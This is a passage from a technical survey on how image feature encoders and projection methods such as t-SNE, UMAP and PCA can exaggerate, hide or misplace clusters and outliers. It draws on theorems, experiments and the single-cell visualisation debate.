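Backgrounds also remain prominent in the vectors. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto unrelated scenes to make 300,000 composite images. They compared each composite's vector with the sum of the vectors for the object and the scene alone. Using model versions of the same size, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer image-text encoder from Google, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. In SigLIP 2, a photograph's vector is thus close to the sum of an object part and a background part.

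If the object and background parts of the vectors all had equal length and were perpendicular to each other, two images that shared only an object or only a background would have a similarity of 0.5, and the map would not favour grouping by object over grouping by background. Real vectors are not perpendicular. In image-text encoders they all point in broadly similar directions, which raises any cosine and probably accounts for some of the high scores. A lower score, like DINOv2's, means only that the background combines with the object in a less simple way, not that it is absent.

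Classification tests give more direct evidence. The Waterbirds test set combines birds with land or water backgrounds, so many appear in the wrong habitat. Without further training, CLIP classified 74.5% of the birds correctly on average, but only 51.3% in its worst combination of bird and background. SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) reports a similar test with people, using videos that put a person performing one action into the setting of another. CLIP classified each video from a single frame, with 400 actions to choose from. Its label matched the person's action 4.32% of the time and the action suggested by the background 15.07% of the time. When the background came from a weather forecast, the label was "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos. SigLIP 2 gave similar overall results. A single frame shows little of a movement, which makes the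 person's action harder to recognise, but the preference for the background is still large.

The flatfish problem, in which an object's usual company stands in for the object, has a recent counterpart as well. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical it is for two kinds of object, $a$ and $b$, to appear in the same photograph, using

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\big[p(a,b) / (p(a)\,p(b))\big]}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

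where $p$ is the share of photographs that contain the object or the pair. The score is 0 if the objects occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always do. Two objects that each appear in 10% of photographs, and together in 5%, score about 0.54. Toasters and microwaves score high, and toasters and cars score low.

Researchers compared how well models recognised each kind of object in photographs where it appeared with its usual companions and in photographs where it appeared with unusual ones. Across five families of current models, including self-supervised and image-text encoders, recognition was 5 to 11 percentage points worse with unusual companions. Larger models narrowed the gap but did not close it, and more training data did not narrow it. Photographs with odd combinations might also be harder for other reasons, such as clutter, so the researchers generated 5,523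 artificial scenes in which they controlled the number of companions, and they found the gap there too.

Gairola and colleagues measured recognition, not position on a map. A model can fail to recognise a skateboard beside a cat even if the photograph's vector lies near those of other skateboards, and it can recognise a flatfish in a photograph whose vector lies among those of people. Their results still suggest that, even with a current encoder, images could form a group on a map because of the objects that usually appear together in them.

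## How the projection exaggerates, hides and misplaces clusters

Projecting feature vectors onto a plane adds errors even when the encoder represents images well. The projection can make weak groups look strong, split a continuous spread of images into pieces, or merge separate groups. The most exact results on these errors are proofs about t-SNE, and many of the experiments use gene activity in single cells instead of photographs. Much of what follows should still apply to image features, because t-SNE receives only a list of vectors in either case.

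### Strong and weak clusters can give the same map

The silhouette score, used earlier to judge how well maps separated blood cell types, can be computed on the feature vectors as well as on the map. Bergam and colleagues computed both to find out how much a well-clustered t-SNE map reveals about the data.

Bergam and colleagues proved that the same t-SNE map can come from data with clusters of almost any strength. For any dataset divided into groups, and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times that of the first, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible final maps for both at every perplexity. (A possible final map is one where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops moving the points.) In the extreme case, a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They proved similar results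 for two other measures of cluster strength, the Calinski-Harabasz and Dunn indices.

The reason is that t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. Suppose that squared distances are 1 within each of two groups and 9 between them, and add 100 to every one:

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 9 | 109 |
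| Distance within a group | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between groups | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Affinity within a group relative to between groups, at $\sigma = 1$ | 55 | 55 |

By the silhouette score, the clusters have all but vanished. The affinities have not changed, because the constant $C$ contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator:

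$$\frac{\exp\left(-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2\right)} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\exp\left(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k} \exp\left(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The factor cancels and the entropy stays the same, so the program finds the same $\sigma_i$ for the chosen perplexity. Every later step uses only the affinities, so two runs from the same random start produce the same map.

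Bergam and colleagues used measurements of 2,638 blood cells to build an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters. Its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the map of the real data, but a plot of all the pairwise distances showed the difference clearly.

However, adding a constant does not change the order of the distances, so every point keeps its nearest neighbors and the kNN accuracy in the feature space stays the same. Points in the impostor dataset are still closer to their own group than to the other, but only by a thin margin. The theorem therefore shows that a wide gap on the map is no evidence of a wide gap in the features, but not that t-SNE created the groups.

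An exact impostor can also need many dimensions, up to one fewer than the number of points. The features of 60,000 images, with 512 numbers per image, have too few dimensions for that, but adding random noise can produce a close approximation. If independent noise in each of the 512 numbers adds 100 to the squared distances on average, the amount added varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 6. With 10,000 numbers per image, the standard deviation would be about 1.5, which is small compared with the difference of 8 between the two kinds of pair in the table.

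Many analysts apply PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact invariance. In tests on 1,000 points from two groups, Bergam and colleagues still found series of datasets with similar maps but very different silhouette scores.

The evidence for UMAP comes from experiments rather than proofs. UMAP positioned the clusters differently for the blood cell dataset and the impostor dataset, but the two maps otherwise looked alike. This is unsurprising, since each point has the same neighbors in both datasets and UMAP's layout depends mainly on which points are neighbors.

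### Nearly identical data can give very different maps

The same invariance means that almost identical datasets can produce very different t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two maps t-SNE can produce for $n$ points, there are two datasets, one for each map, whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. They started with any dataset that produces each map, shrank it, and added a constant to all its squared distances to bring them close to 1. Neither operation changes the map.

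In a regular simplex, every point is the same distance from every other point. Three points form an equilateral triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and each further point needs another dimension. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances in a 200-point simplex by at most 1% and got strikingly different t-SNE maps depending on the changes. UMAP was just as unstable on the same datasets.

These changes were designed to produce particular pictures, and random errors of the same size would be unlikely to produce them. Still, high-dimensional data often lie fairly close to a simplex, meaning that the distances between all pairs of points are similar. When small differences are the only structure in the data, t-SNE magnifies them to fill the map, and a viewer cannot tell from the map how small they were.

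### One added point can dissolve two clusters

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that are present. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds as expected. They then added a single point at the average position of all the others. On the new map, the two clusters were gone. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. The effect persisted in tests with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

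In a high-dimensional feature space, two points from the same cloud are nearly as far apart as two points from different clouds, while the average position is much closer to all of them. If $n$ points have squared distances of 1 from each other, their average lies at a squared distance of only $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2n}$ from each. A point added at the average thus becomes the nearest neighbor of most of the others. For 400 equidistant points and a perplexity of 30, the entropy formula assigns about 55% of each original point's affinity to the added point and divides the rest among the other 399, so a perplexity of 30 doesn't guarantee 30 neighbors of similar weight.

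Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can produce the same maps from datasets that differ in how clustered they are. Their proof uses a perplexity of 1, where all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbor. They constructed one dataset with a silhouette score of 0 and another with a score of 0.42. After they added the average of each dataset's points to it as an extra point, t-SNE had the same possible maps for both. At ordinary perplexities, the evidence is experimental.

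UMAP reacted less to a single added point, although several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably. For a test on real data, Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. When they added 220 points, each built to link articles that did not belong together, the silhouette score of the t-SNE map fell by half.

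An ordinary data point has much less influence. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, removed one point at a time from samples of 1,000 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The rest of the t-SNE map moved by about 4% of the layout's overall size. The two results are compatible because removing a typical image affects only its few neighbors, whereas the point added in the other experiment was a neighbor of nearly everything.

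### When the clusters can be trusted

Bergam and colleagues also cite proofs from 2018 and 2019 that t-SNE, run in the usual way, will show roughly spherical clusters as separate if they are far enough apart in the data. But a map with well-separated clusters can also come from features that are barely separated.

The separation conditions in the proofs are also demanding. *t-SNE is not optimized to reveal clusters in data* (2021), which Bergam and colleagues discuss, presents real datasets that do not meet them and whose clear clusters t-SNE fails to show even after reasonable tuning. A map that shows only an unstructured blob is therefore weak evidence that a collection has no groups.

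t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can also be useful. Noise spread over many independent dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each squared distance, and t-SNE discards that amount. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points approached equality, but the t-SNE map still showed two groups.

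Methods that try to reproduce the distances, such as multidimensional scaling (MDS), work poorly on such data. When de Bodt and colleagues applied MDS to their Wikipedia paragraphs, the plot was fuzzy and had no useful structure, because nearly all the distances were similar and so many points cannot be equally far apart on a plane. t-SNE could find topics in the same vectors because it ignores the overall size of the distances, which is also why the gaps in its maps are a poor guide to the margin between groups.

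### Gaps, sizes and distances on the map

A gap between two clusters suggests that few images fall between them. Liu and colleagues tested this by using t-SNE to map a classifier's features for CIFAR-10 images. They checked where the ambiguous images landed, meaning those for which the classifier spread its probability over several classes. Many were inside well-separated clusters, so the map showed far less uncertainty than the features contained.

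To explain this, they fixed all the points on a finished map and asked where one additional point would go as its input moved gradually from the centre of one group to the centre of another. The best position jumped across the map instead of moving smoothly, so an image halfway between two groups has to join one or the other. Liu and colleagues found the same effect with 500 points from two overlapping clouds that were already two-dimensional, so a loss of dimensions cannot explain the false gap. With a perplexity of 5 instead of 50, the map also broke into many small, meaningless fragments.

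De Bodt and colleagues give an example from human genetics of how these maps can mislead. On t-SNE and UMAP maps of 3,450 people from 26 populations, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. PCA showed more of the continuous variation but needed more than two components.

*Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* (2022) includes a test on three-dimensional points that outline a mammoth, so the true shape is known. t-SNE and UMAP separated connected parts of the animal into false clusters, and the results looked little like a mammoth.

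The size of a cluster is no more reliable than the gap around it, because t-SNE adapts the width $\sigma_i$ to the local spread. Suppose two distant groups have the same arrangement, but all distances in one are ten times as large. The widths in that group will also be ten times as large, the affinities will be the same in both, and the groups will take up about the same area on the map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) reports that, in an atlas of 86,024 cells from a small worm, nonlinear maps can make cell types look sparser or denser than they are.

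Distances between clusters are even harder to interpret. Two groups that share no neighbors have affinities near zero, whether they are moderately different or completely unrelated. Moderately different groups are therefore not pulled closer together than unrelated ones, and repulsion and the starting positions largely determine where the groups end up. In de Bodt and colleagues' maps of 23,800 mouse brain cells, t-SNE and UMAP separated about a dozen families but did not show how these grouped into three larger classes, which were clear in the PCA and MDS maps.

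Current programs often start from an informative layout, such as the first two principal components, instead of random positions. Groups that start in sensible positions relative to each other are more likely to stay there.

Starting from PCA does not help the map distinguish strong clusters from weak ones. Adding a constant to all squared distances preserves the directions of the principal components and changes only the scale along each, so the PCA start for an impostor dataset looks much like the original one. Bergam and colleagues' theorem also covers every possible final map, including the one with the lowest loss, so even a program that always found the best solution could not tell strong clusters from weak ones.

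### Why some neighbors have to be lost

The results so far concern particular methods. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked what any method could achieve. They treated the data as a graph in which links join neighboring points. A map preserves the graph if some radius $r$ exists such that

$$\text{distance}(u, v) < r \;\text{ for neighbors}, \qquad \text{distance}(u, v) \geq \alpha r \;\text{ for all other pairs}$$

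With $\alpha = 1$, joining every pair of points on the map that are closer than $r$ recovers the original links. A smaller $\alpha$ allows some overlap between the distances of neighboring and non-neighboring pairs. The condition doesn't otherwise constrain distances between non-neighbors, so it is much weaker than requiring the map to preserve distances.

This requirement can still be impossible to meet. Suppose a photograph has six neighbors, none of which are neighbors of each other. With $\alpha = 1$, all six would have to lie within a distance $r$ of the photograph and more than $r$ from each other, but at most five points in a plane can satisfy both conditions.

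Snoeck and colleagues proved that for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points, even when the map may use any distance. With Euclidean distance and $\alpha = 1$, almost all graphs with $n$ points need at least $n/15 - 1/4$ dimensions, which is about 4,000 for 60,000 images.

These numbers overstate the problem for image collections. "Almost all graphs" refers to graphs in which half of all possible pairs are linked, so each of 60,000 images would have about 30,000 neighbors. Snoeck and colleagues also studied graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbors, and there the required dimension grows slowly with the size of the collection. For 60,000 images with 16 neighbors each, their formula gives a minimum of about 1.9 dimensions, which does not rule out a plane. Some graphs, such as chains, rings and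 groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, need only a few dimensions at any size.

The condition also uses one radius for the whole map, so a map with dense and sparse regions could fail it even if every point's nearest neighbors stay in the right order. The proofs show that no method is guaranteed to keep the neighbors in every dataset. The number lost in a particular dataset has to be measured.

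Even in random graphs with strong clusters, where points have many links inside their cluster and fewer to other clusters, the required dimension typically grew with the number of points. Snoeck and colleagues see no conflict with the guarantees for t-SNE, because those concern whole clusters and their own results concern the neighbors of single points. The best parametric maps of MNIST discussed earlier show both effects, since they grouped the digits well but lost most of each image's neighbors.

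### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to display gene activity measurements, often from tens of thousands of cells, and have argued for years about whether they should. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) conclude that the distortions make these maps counter-productive for exploring data.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbors on the map. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. A value of 0.7 corresponds to about 14 shared neighbors out of 30. Larger distances were also distorted. Rankings of cell types by their distance from one another on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the data.

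Their next test used groups of three to eight cells, all equally far apart within each group. These distances were small in some groups and large in others, but both sorts of group scattered in the same way on a UMAP map. In another example, two methods for merging data from different laboratories mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but UMAP showed one result as well mixed and the other as unmixed, so a researcher choosing between the methods by eye would have chosen on the basis of an artefact.

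In the best-known part of the paper, Chari and Pachter trained an autoencoder, Picasso, to arrange cells in any chosen outline, such as an elephant, while preserving some of the distances between them. The elephant-shaped map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They concluded that the shapes on ordinary maps are similarly arbitrary.

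In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but disputed the conclusion. Both measures assess distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve, and a PCA plot scored higher on both than all the other maps. Lause and colleagues therefore added measures of neighbors and clusters. On all three datasets, the type of more than 90% of cells could be predicted correctly from their neighbors on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, compared with less than 62% on the PCA and elephant maps. t-SNE and UMAP kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbors, while the other two kept less than 5%. The silhouette scores of t-SNE and UMAP were also higher by more than 0.3.

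The cell types in these tests came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that produce clusters. Lause and colleagues checked this with a simulated dataset with known classes, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated the classes while PCA and the elephant did not. This result answers the elephant argument well. Higher silhouette scores are weaker evidence for the maps, given what Bergam and colleagues later proved about the measure. On the real data, t-SNE and UMAP scored much higher than the original measurements did. Lause and colleagues attributed this to distances being uninformative in high dimensions, but exaggerated separation would produce the same scores.

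The reply addresses only the elephant, not Chari and Pachter's other findings, including the contradictory pictures of mixing. The two sides largely agree on the facts about neighbors. Lause and colleagues also found that every map lost more than 60% of the ten nearest neighbors, but they argue that the replacements usually come from close by and have the same cell type.

Chari and Pachter agree with Lause and colleagues that the maps distort distances and that researchers should not calculate further results from map coordinates. They disagree about using the maps for exploration. Chari and Pachter argue that viewers who cannot tell which patterns are distortions learn little and tend to adjust the settings until the map shows what they expected. Lause and colleagues think the maps can suggest hypotheses to test on the original data. Their position looks stronger for photographs than for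 cells, because anyone can open the images in a suspicious cluster and see what they have in common, although this check does not reveal groups that the map failed to separate.

### How researchers read the maps

The advice to treat maps as hypotheses helps only if people follow it. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business to see how scientists outside computer science use these maps. They chose the papers partly at random from those with more than five citations. PCA was by far the most common method, so not all the warnings about t-SNE apply to these papers.

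The most common way of reading a plot was to compare several clusters, which 65% of the papers did. Nearly half (48%) gave meaning to regions, axes or quadrants of the plot, and only 7% discussed outliers. Many used the plot to test an idea rather than to find one. One physics paper reports measurements of honey samples with an electronic tongue, and treats the separation of the samples on a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify the flowers they came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest answering such questions by training a classifier on all the measurements, since the plot discards some of the information.

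They describe several recurring mistakes:

- Some authors treated the distance between two clusters as a measure of how different the groups were, although the method did not preserve such distances.
- Others labelled the axes of t-SNE or UMAP plots, or defined four groups by the four quadrants. Rotating a t-SNE map leaves its cost unchanged, so neither its axes nor its quadrants have a meaning of their own.
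- Some ran statistical tests on the reduced coordinates. This uses the data twice, once to create the pattern and once to test it.
- Many left out settings such as the perplexity, so readers could not tell whether the authors had tried several maps and shown the most convincing one.

Cashman and colleagues call misinterpretation common, but they counted the ways people read a plot, not the errors they made. Their sample was also small, and it is better evidence of what kinds of mistake occur than of how often they occur.

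Colour can also mislead. On a map of handwritten digits, Chari and Pachter found digits of one class mixed into clusters that seemed to belong to another. They suggest that the order in which the program draws the points may hide these digits, so a cluster that looks uniformly red may have blue points underneath.

### What is known about parametric maps

Bergam and colleagues proved their theorems only for t-SNE, ran additional experiments with non-parametric UMAP, and did not test a trained projector. Parametric t-SNE computes its affinities with the same formula as t-SNE, so adding a constant to the squared distances leaves its training target unchanged. But changing the distances requires changing the feature vectors, which are the network's input. The network might therefore learn a different map from the impostor data, and the proof does not establish whether it would.

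t-SimCNE does not compute distances between feature vectors at all, so the argument about an added constant does not apply to it. This does not make its gaps a measure of separation, because its loss falls whenever unrelated images move further apart.

The sudden jumps that Liu and colleagues describe should be less of a problem for trained projectors. They point out that PCA has no such jumps because it is a continuous function, and the usual neural networks are continuous too. An image halfway between two groups can land between them, although a very steep function could still leave few images there. Huang and colleagues' blurred digits, described earlier, suggest that projectors trained on fixed inputs more often hide real gaps than create false ones.

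Snoeck and colleagues' limits apply to any method of placing points, whether or not it is trained. The elephant is also a parametric map, since a network produced it, but its makers designed it to be arbitrary, so its scores are weak evidence about projectors built to preserve neighbors. De Bodt and colleagues note that researchers have only recently begun to study systematically how using a network changes the map. A direct test would train the same projector on a dataset and on its impostor, then compare the two maps. Neither Bergam and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues did this.

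## Outliers and newly added images

Most points on the t-SimCNE map of CIFAR-10 belong to a cluster, but a few lie alone in the white space. Böhm and colleagues looked at eight of these images. One labelled "ship" shows a person on a jet ski. Three others, two labelled "truck" and one labelled "plane", show nothing they could identify. The remaining four show a cat that almost blurs into its background, a cat's silhouette, a "deer" emerging from water, and a pile of mud with a truck behind it.

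Anyone browsing 60,000 thumbnails would probably miss such images, so the map was clearly useful, though it is hard to say how useful. Böhm and colleagues examined the points that stood out and had no list of CIFAR-10's strange images to compare them with, so the eight examples don't show how many equally strange images lie inside the clusters.

### How remote a point can look on a t-SNE map

Bergam and colleagues, who proved that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, also proved that it cannot show extreme outliers. Their measure of remoteness is the outlier number. Take one point $x_0$ and draw the smallest convex region around all the others, which on a plane is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The outlier number compares the gap between $x_0$ and this region with the diameter of the rest of the data, meaning the largest distance between any two of the other points:

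$$\alpha(X) = \max_{x_0} \frac{\text{distance from } x_0 \text{ to the region around the others}}{\max\{1,\ \text{diameter of the others}\}}$$

The 1 in the denominator keeps the ratio finite if all the other points coincide. If the other points span a distance of 10 and $x_0$ lies 50 away from the region around them, the outlier number is 5.

The theorem limits the outlier number of every map to which t-SNE's gradient descent can converge, for any dataset and any perplexity. The limit is 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows and is about 0.03 for 100 points. This limit holds whether the outlier number of the data is 5 or 5,000.

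The reason lies in the averaging step, which leaves even a remote point with a noticeable total affinity. Since the probabilities $p_{j|0}$ add up to 1, the total for $x_0$ is

$$\sum_j p_{0j} = \frac{1 + \sum_j p_{0|j}}{2n} \geq \frac{1}{2n}$$

Affinities on the map have no such minimum. They depend on actual distances, so a point's total affinity shrinks towards zero as it moves away from the others. Suppose the other points span a distance of 10 and one point lies 50 away from them. Its total affinity is at most about $0.04/n$ on the map but at least $0.5/n$ in the data. The gradient therefore pulls the point inward, and the map is not yet final.

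The theorem's limit of 3.266 doesn't alone explain why maps fail to show outliers, since a point three map-widths away from everything else would be easy to see. The experiments are more worrying, because t-SNE seldom showed an outlier number above 0.2 and sometimes put outliers inside the region around the other points, which makes the number zero. PCA roughly preserved the outlier number of the data.

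Bergam and colleagues compared PCA and t-SNE on a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They mapped a subset of 5,050 transactions, including 50 frauds, each described by 30 numbers. All of the frauds were outliers relative to the regular transactions, meaning that their outlier number was above zero. The PCA plot kept most of them apart from the rest, while the t-SNE plot mixed them in. An investigator with only an uncoloured t-SNE map would have had little reason to suspect fraud.

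Even fifty outliers can form a cluster of their own only if they resemble one another. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated outliers at the same distance $R$ from the centre of the data are typically about $1.4R$ apart. Each is closer to the ordinary points than to the other outlier, so t-SNE attaches it to the ordinary points. This may be why the t-SNE map absorbed all the outliers, and the topics stayed as well separated as before, when Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 remote points to their 2,225 news articles. A batch of near-identical foreign images, such as scanned forms in a folder of holiday photographs, can form a visible cluster because their nearest neighbours are each other.

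UMAP also hid remote outliers and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge. PCA can instead make outliers too prominent, and they dominated the plot in a test with two clusters and up to 100 outliers.

### What an isolated point is worth

The jet ski is consistent with the theorem. A point in a gap between clusters usually lies inside the region that encloses all the other points, so its outlier number is zero even if it looks isolated. Bergam and colleagues measure distance from the whole collection, but a viewer also notices a point that belongs to none of the nearby groups.

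The theorem doesn't cover t-SimCNE, because the proof needs each point to have a guaranteed affinity to other data points, and t-SimCNE pairs each image only with altered views of itself. The views of an odd photograph can therefore sit together in an otherwise empty part of the map. This could be why outliers stood out more on Böhm and colleagues' map than on t-SNE maps of SimCLR features, though they did not test the explanation.

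Some of the eight images also seem to be isolated because they are hard to interpret rather than because their subject is rare. CIFAR-10 has thousands of cats, but few of them are silhouettes. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) describes the same pattern on a t-SNE map of six dog breeds. It draws each photograph as a circle that becomes larger and more transparent as a pretrained model's uncertainty about the image rises. The cores of the clusters contained small, solid circles for typical photographs. The borders and outliers included many large, faint circles, often for dogs partly out of the frame or facing in a direction that hid the breed.

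Many photographs that landed in another breed's region were also highly uncertain. These are not isolated, and on a map without labels they would look like any other point in the cluster. Opening an isolated image takes a few seconds and may well reveal a mistake, but a collection may contain many outliers even if its map has no isolated points.

### Every new image gets a position

People often want to add images after a map is made, such as this week's scans to a map of last year's. A projector does this in one pass. Ordinary t-SNE maps can use a simple rule, which Kobak and Berens (2019) applied in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* to place 46 cells from one experiment on a much larger map from another. They found each new cell's ten nearest neighbors in the original data and put the cell at the median of those neighbors' map positions. The resulting positions agreed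 very well with the cells' previously assigned types.

Fixed maps are useful in interactive tools. *InfoCIR* (2026), an image search system, uses UMAP to place new search prompts on a reference map in real time. The map is meant for checking which items are neighbours, not for measuring distances. *A New Approach to Large Multiomics Data Integration* trained a network to reproduce the t-SNE map of one slice of mouse brain, then applied the network to 29 more slices in about 1.5 seconds each. The same anatomical features had the same colours in every slice.

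All of these methods also return a position for an input that does not belong on the map. On a map of blood cells, the median rule would place a photograph of a teapot among the ten cells most similar to it, however different they are. A projector will compute two coordinates from any list of numbers of the right length, but its training controls the output only for inputs like those in the training set. *Diffusion Nets* (2015) calls the positions of outliers uninformative and warns that they can lead to mistakes.

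Boytsov, Fouquet and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Exploring Dynamic High-Dimensional Datasets with LION-tSNE*, measured how serious the problem is. They made a t-SNE map of 2,500 MNIST digits, then added 1,000 new digits, each very close to one already on the map. They also added 1,000 images of random noise, each further from its nearest digit than any digit was from its own nearest neighbor. A good method should put the new digits into the right clusters and leave the noise outside them.

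The table gives two scores for some of the methods. The first is the share of a new digit's ten nearest neighbors on the map that are in the same class. For the second, Boytsov and colleagues compared each noise image's distance to the nearest digit on the map with the digits' distances to their own nearest neighbors. A value of 50 means that the noise is as close to a digit as a typical digit is, and they regarded 90 or more as acceptable.

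| Placement method | New digits: neighbors of the right class | Noise: percentile of distance to the nearest digit |
|---|---|---|
| Network, two hidden layers of 250 units | 78.3% | 83 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 500 units | 78.7% | 82 |
| Network, one hidden layer of 500 units | 72.3% | 61 |
| Kernelized t-SNE, narrowest kernel | 87.8% | 18 |
| Gradient descent from the nearest digit's position | 87.8% | 97 |
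| LION-tSNE, radius at the 99th percentile | 87.8% | 100 |

The best possible score for the new digits was about 88%. Kernelized t-SNE, which interpolates between existing points with bell-shaped weights, reached that score but put most of the noise well inside the clusters. The networks placed noise close to the clusters or inside them. Parametric t-SNE, which Boytsov and colleagues trained separately on 60,000 digits, did no better, placing noise at only the 64th percentile.

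LION-tSNE, the method they propose, avoids the problem by checking for outliers before it chooses a position. It counts the existing images within a set radius of the new one in the original space. If there are at least two, it averages their map positions, giving the closest ones the most weight. A single neighbor counts only if it is an outlier itself. If there are none, the method puts the new image in a random empty cell of the map, away from all other points, so the position means only that the image is unlike the rest.

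A larger radius mistakes fewer ordinary images for outliers but may miss real outliers. Boytsov and colleagues set the radius from the distances between existing digits and their nearest neighbors. With the radius at the 90th percentile of these distances, LION-tSNE treated 15% of 10,000 ordinary new digits as outliers. This fell to 8.5% at the 95th percentile, 1.9% at the 99th and zero at the maximum. A large radius is safe in this test because random noise is far from every digit, but it might miss letters or badly scanned digits, which would be closer. Boytsov and colleagues acknowledge that their test defines an outlier the same way their method does.

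Their figures are also consistent with Bergam and colleagues' argument about affinities. t-SNE's cost function was slightly higher when LION-tSNE put the noise in empty space (1.1239) than when other interpolation methods put it in or near the clusters (about 1.1224). Minimising the cost function alone therefore does not favour isolating an outlier.

### Unfamiliar images on maps of learned features

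Tests on random noise and raw pixels are artificial. A trained encoder may already separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, or it may give both nearly the same feature vectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) uses t-SNE and UMAP to map classifiers' features for both kinds of image. Many unfamiliar images lay apart from the known classes, but some were close to a particular class. Images from datasets similar to the training data tended to lie closer to the known classes than those from very different datasets.

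The overlap was greater with UMAP, and the paper takes this as a sign that some unfamiliar images have features similar to those of familiar ones. That may be true, but if both maps start from the same features, the additional overlap on the UMAP map must come from the projection. This would fit UMAP's tendency to place outliers inside clusters.

Pathologists have used map positions to detect outliers. *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection* (2018) made a t-SNE map of learned features for 13 classes of tissue, with roughly 350 to 600 small image tiles per class. It then placed up to 100 tiles from each new slide on the map. A tile inside a cluster received that cluster's class, and a tile outside every cluster was counted as an undefined "outlier". This method can detect unfamiliar tissue that lands outside the clusters, but if the projection places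 such tissue inside a cluster, it would be misclassified without warning.

Before using the map, the researchers compared each training tile with its 300 nearest neighbors on it and removed tiles that lay far from their class. They did this to exclude mislabelled tiles and tiles with features of several classes. The removal made the map easier to read, but it also partly caused the gaps in it. An ordinary tile with mixed features may look like an outlier because similar tiles were removed.

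### Small changes to familiar images

New images can land in the wrong place on the map even when their content is familiar. Where a projector is very steep, a small change in the input, such as sensor noise, moves the image far across the map. Dennig and Keim (2026), in *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections*, tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They made a UMAP or t-SNE map and trained a fully connected network to copy it. For each class they chose an anchor, a typical image near the centre of the class on the map, and made 2,000 copies of it with Gaussian noise in every pixel, weak enough to leave the images recognisable.

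Write $z_0$ for the anchor's map position and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the positions of its noisy copies. Dennig and Keim compute three measures of stability. The mean displacement is the average distance that the copies move:

$$D_{\text{dev}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|z_i - z_0\|$$

The displacement bias is the distance from the anchor to the average position of the copies:

$$D_{\text{bias}} = \left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N z_i - z_0\right\|$$

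If the copies scatter evenly around the anchor, the bias is close to zero, and if they all move the same way, it equals the mean displacement. The third measure is the share of copies that end up closer to another class's anchor than to their own. Averages over ten runs for this wrong-anchor error are as follows:

| Network | MNIST, UMAP | Fashion-MNIST, UMAP | MNIST, t-SNE | Fashion-MNIST, t-SNE |
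|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (three layers of 512 units) | 29.4% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 19.2% |
| Small, with Jacobian regularization | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Large (six layers of 1,024 units) | 6.9% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 16.4% |
| Large, with Jacobian regularization | 0.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

With the small network and UMAP, 29% of the noisy digits landed nearest the wrong anchor. The anchors were typical digits from the middle of their classes, so images near a class border might be misplaced even more often.

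For the same network, the copies' mean displacement was 1.80 and the bias 1.76, so nearly all of their movement was a shared drift. The way the noise was added may explain some of this drift. Dennig and Keim cut off pixel values below 0, the value for black, so noise can only brighten a black background. With their noise level, the average black pixel rises by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the copies of a digit therefore have a slightly grey background that no training image had.

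Jacobian regularization makes the projector less steep. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of slopes that gives the change in each map coordinate for a small change in each pixel. Training adds a penalty on the sum of its squared entries:

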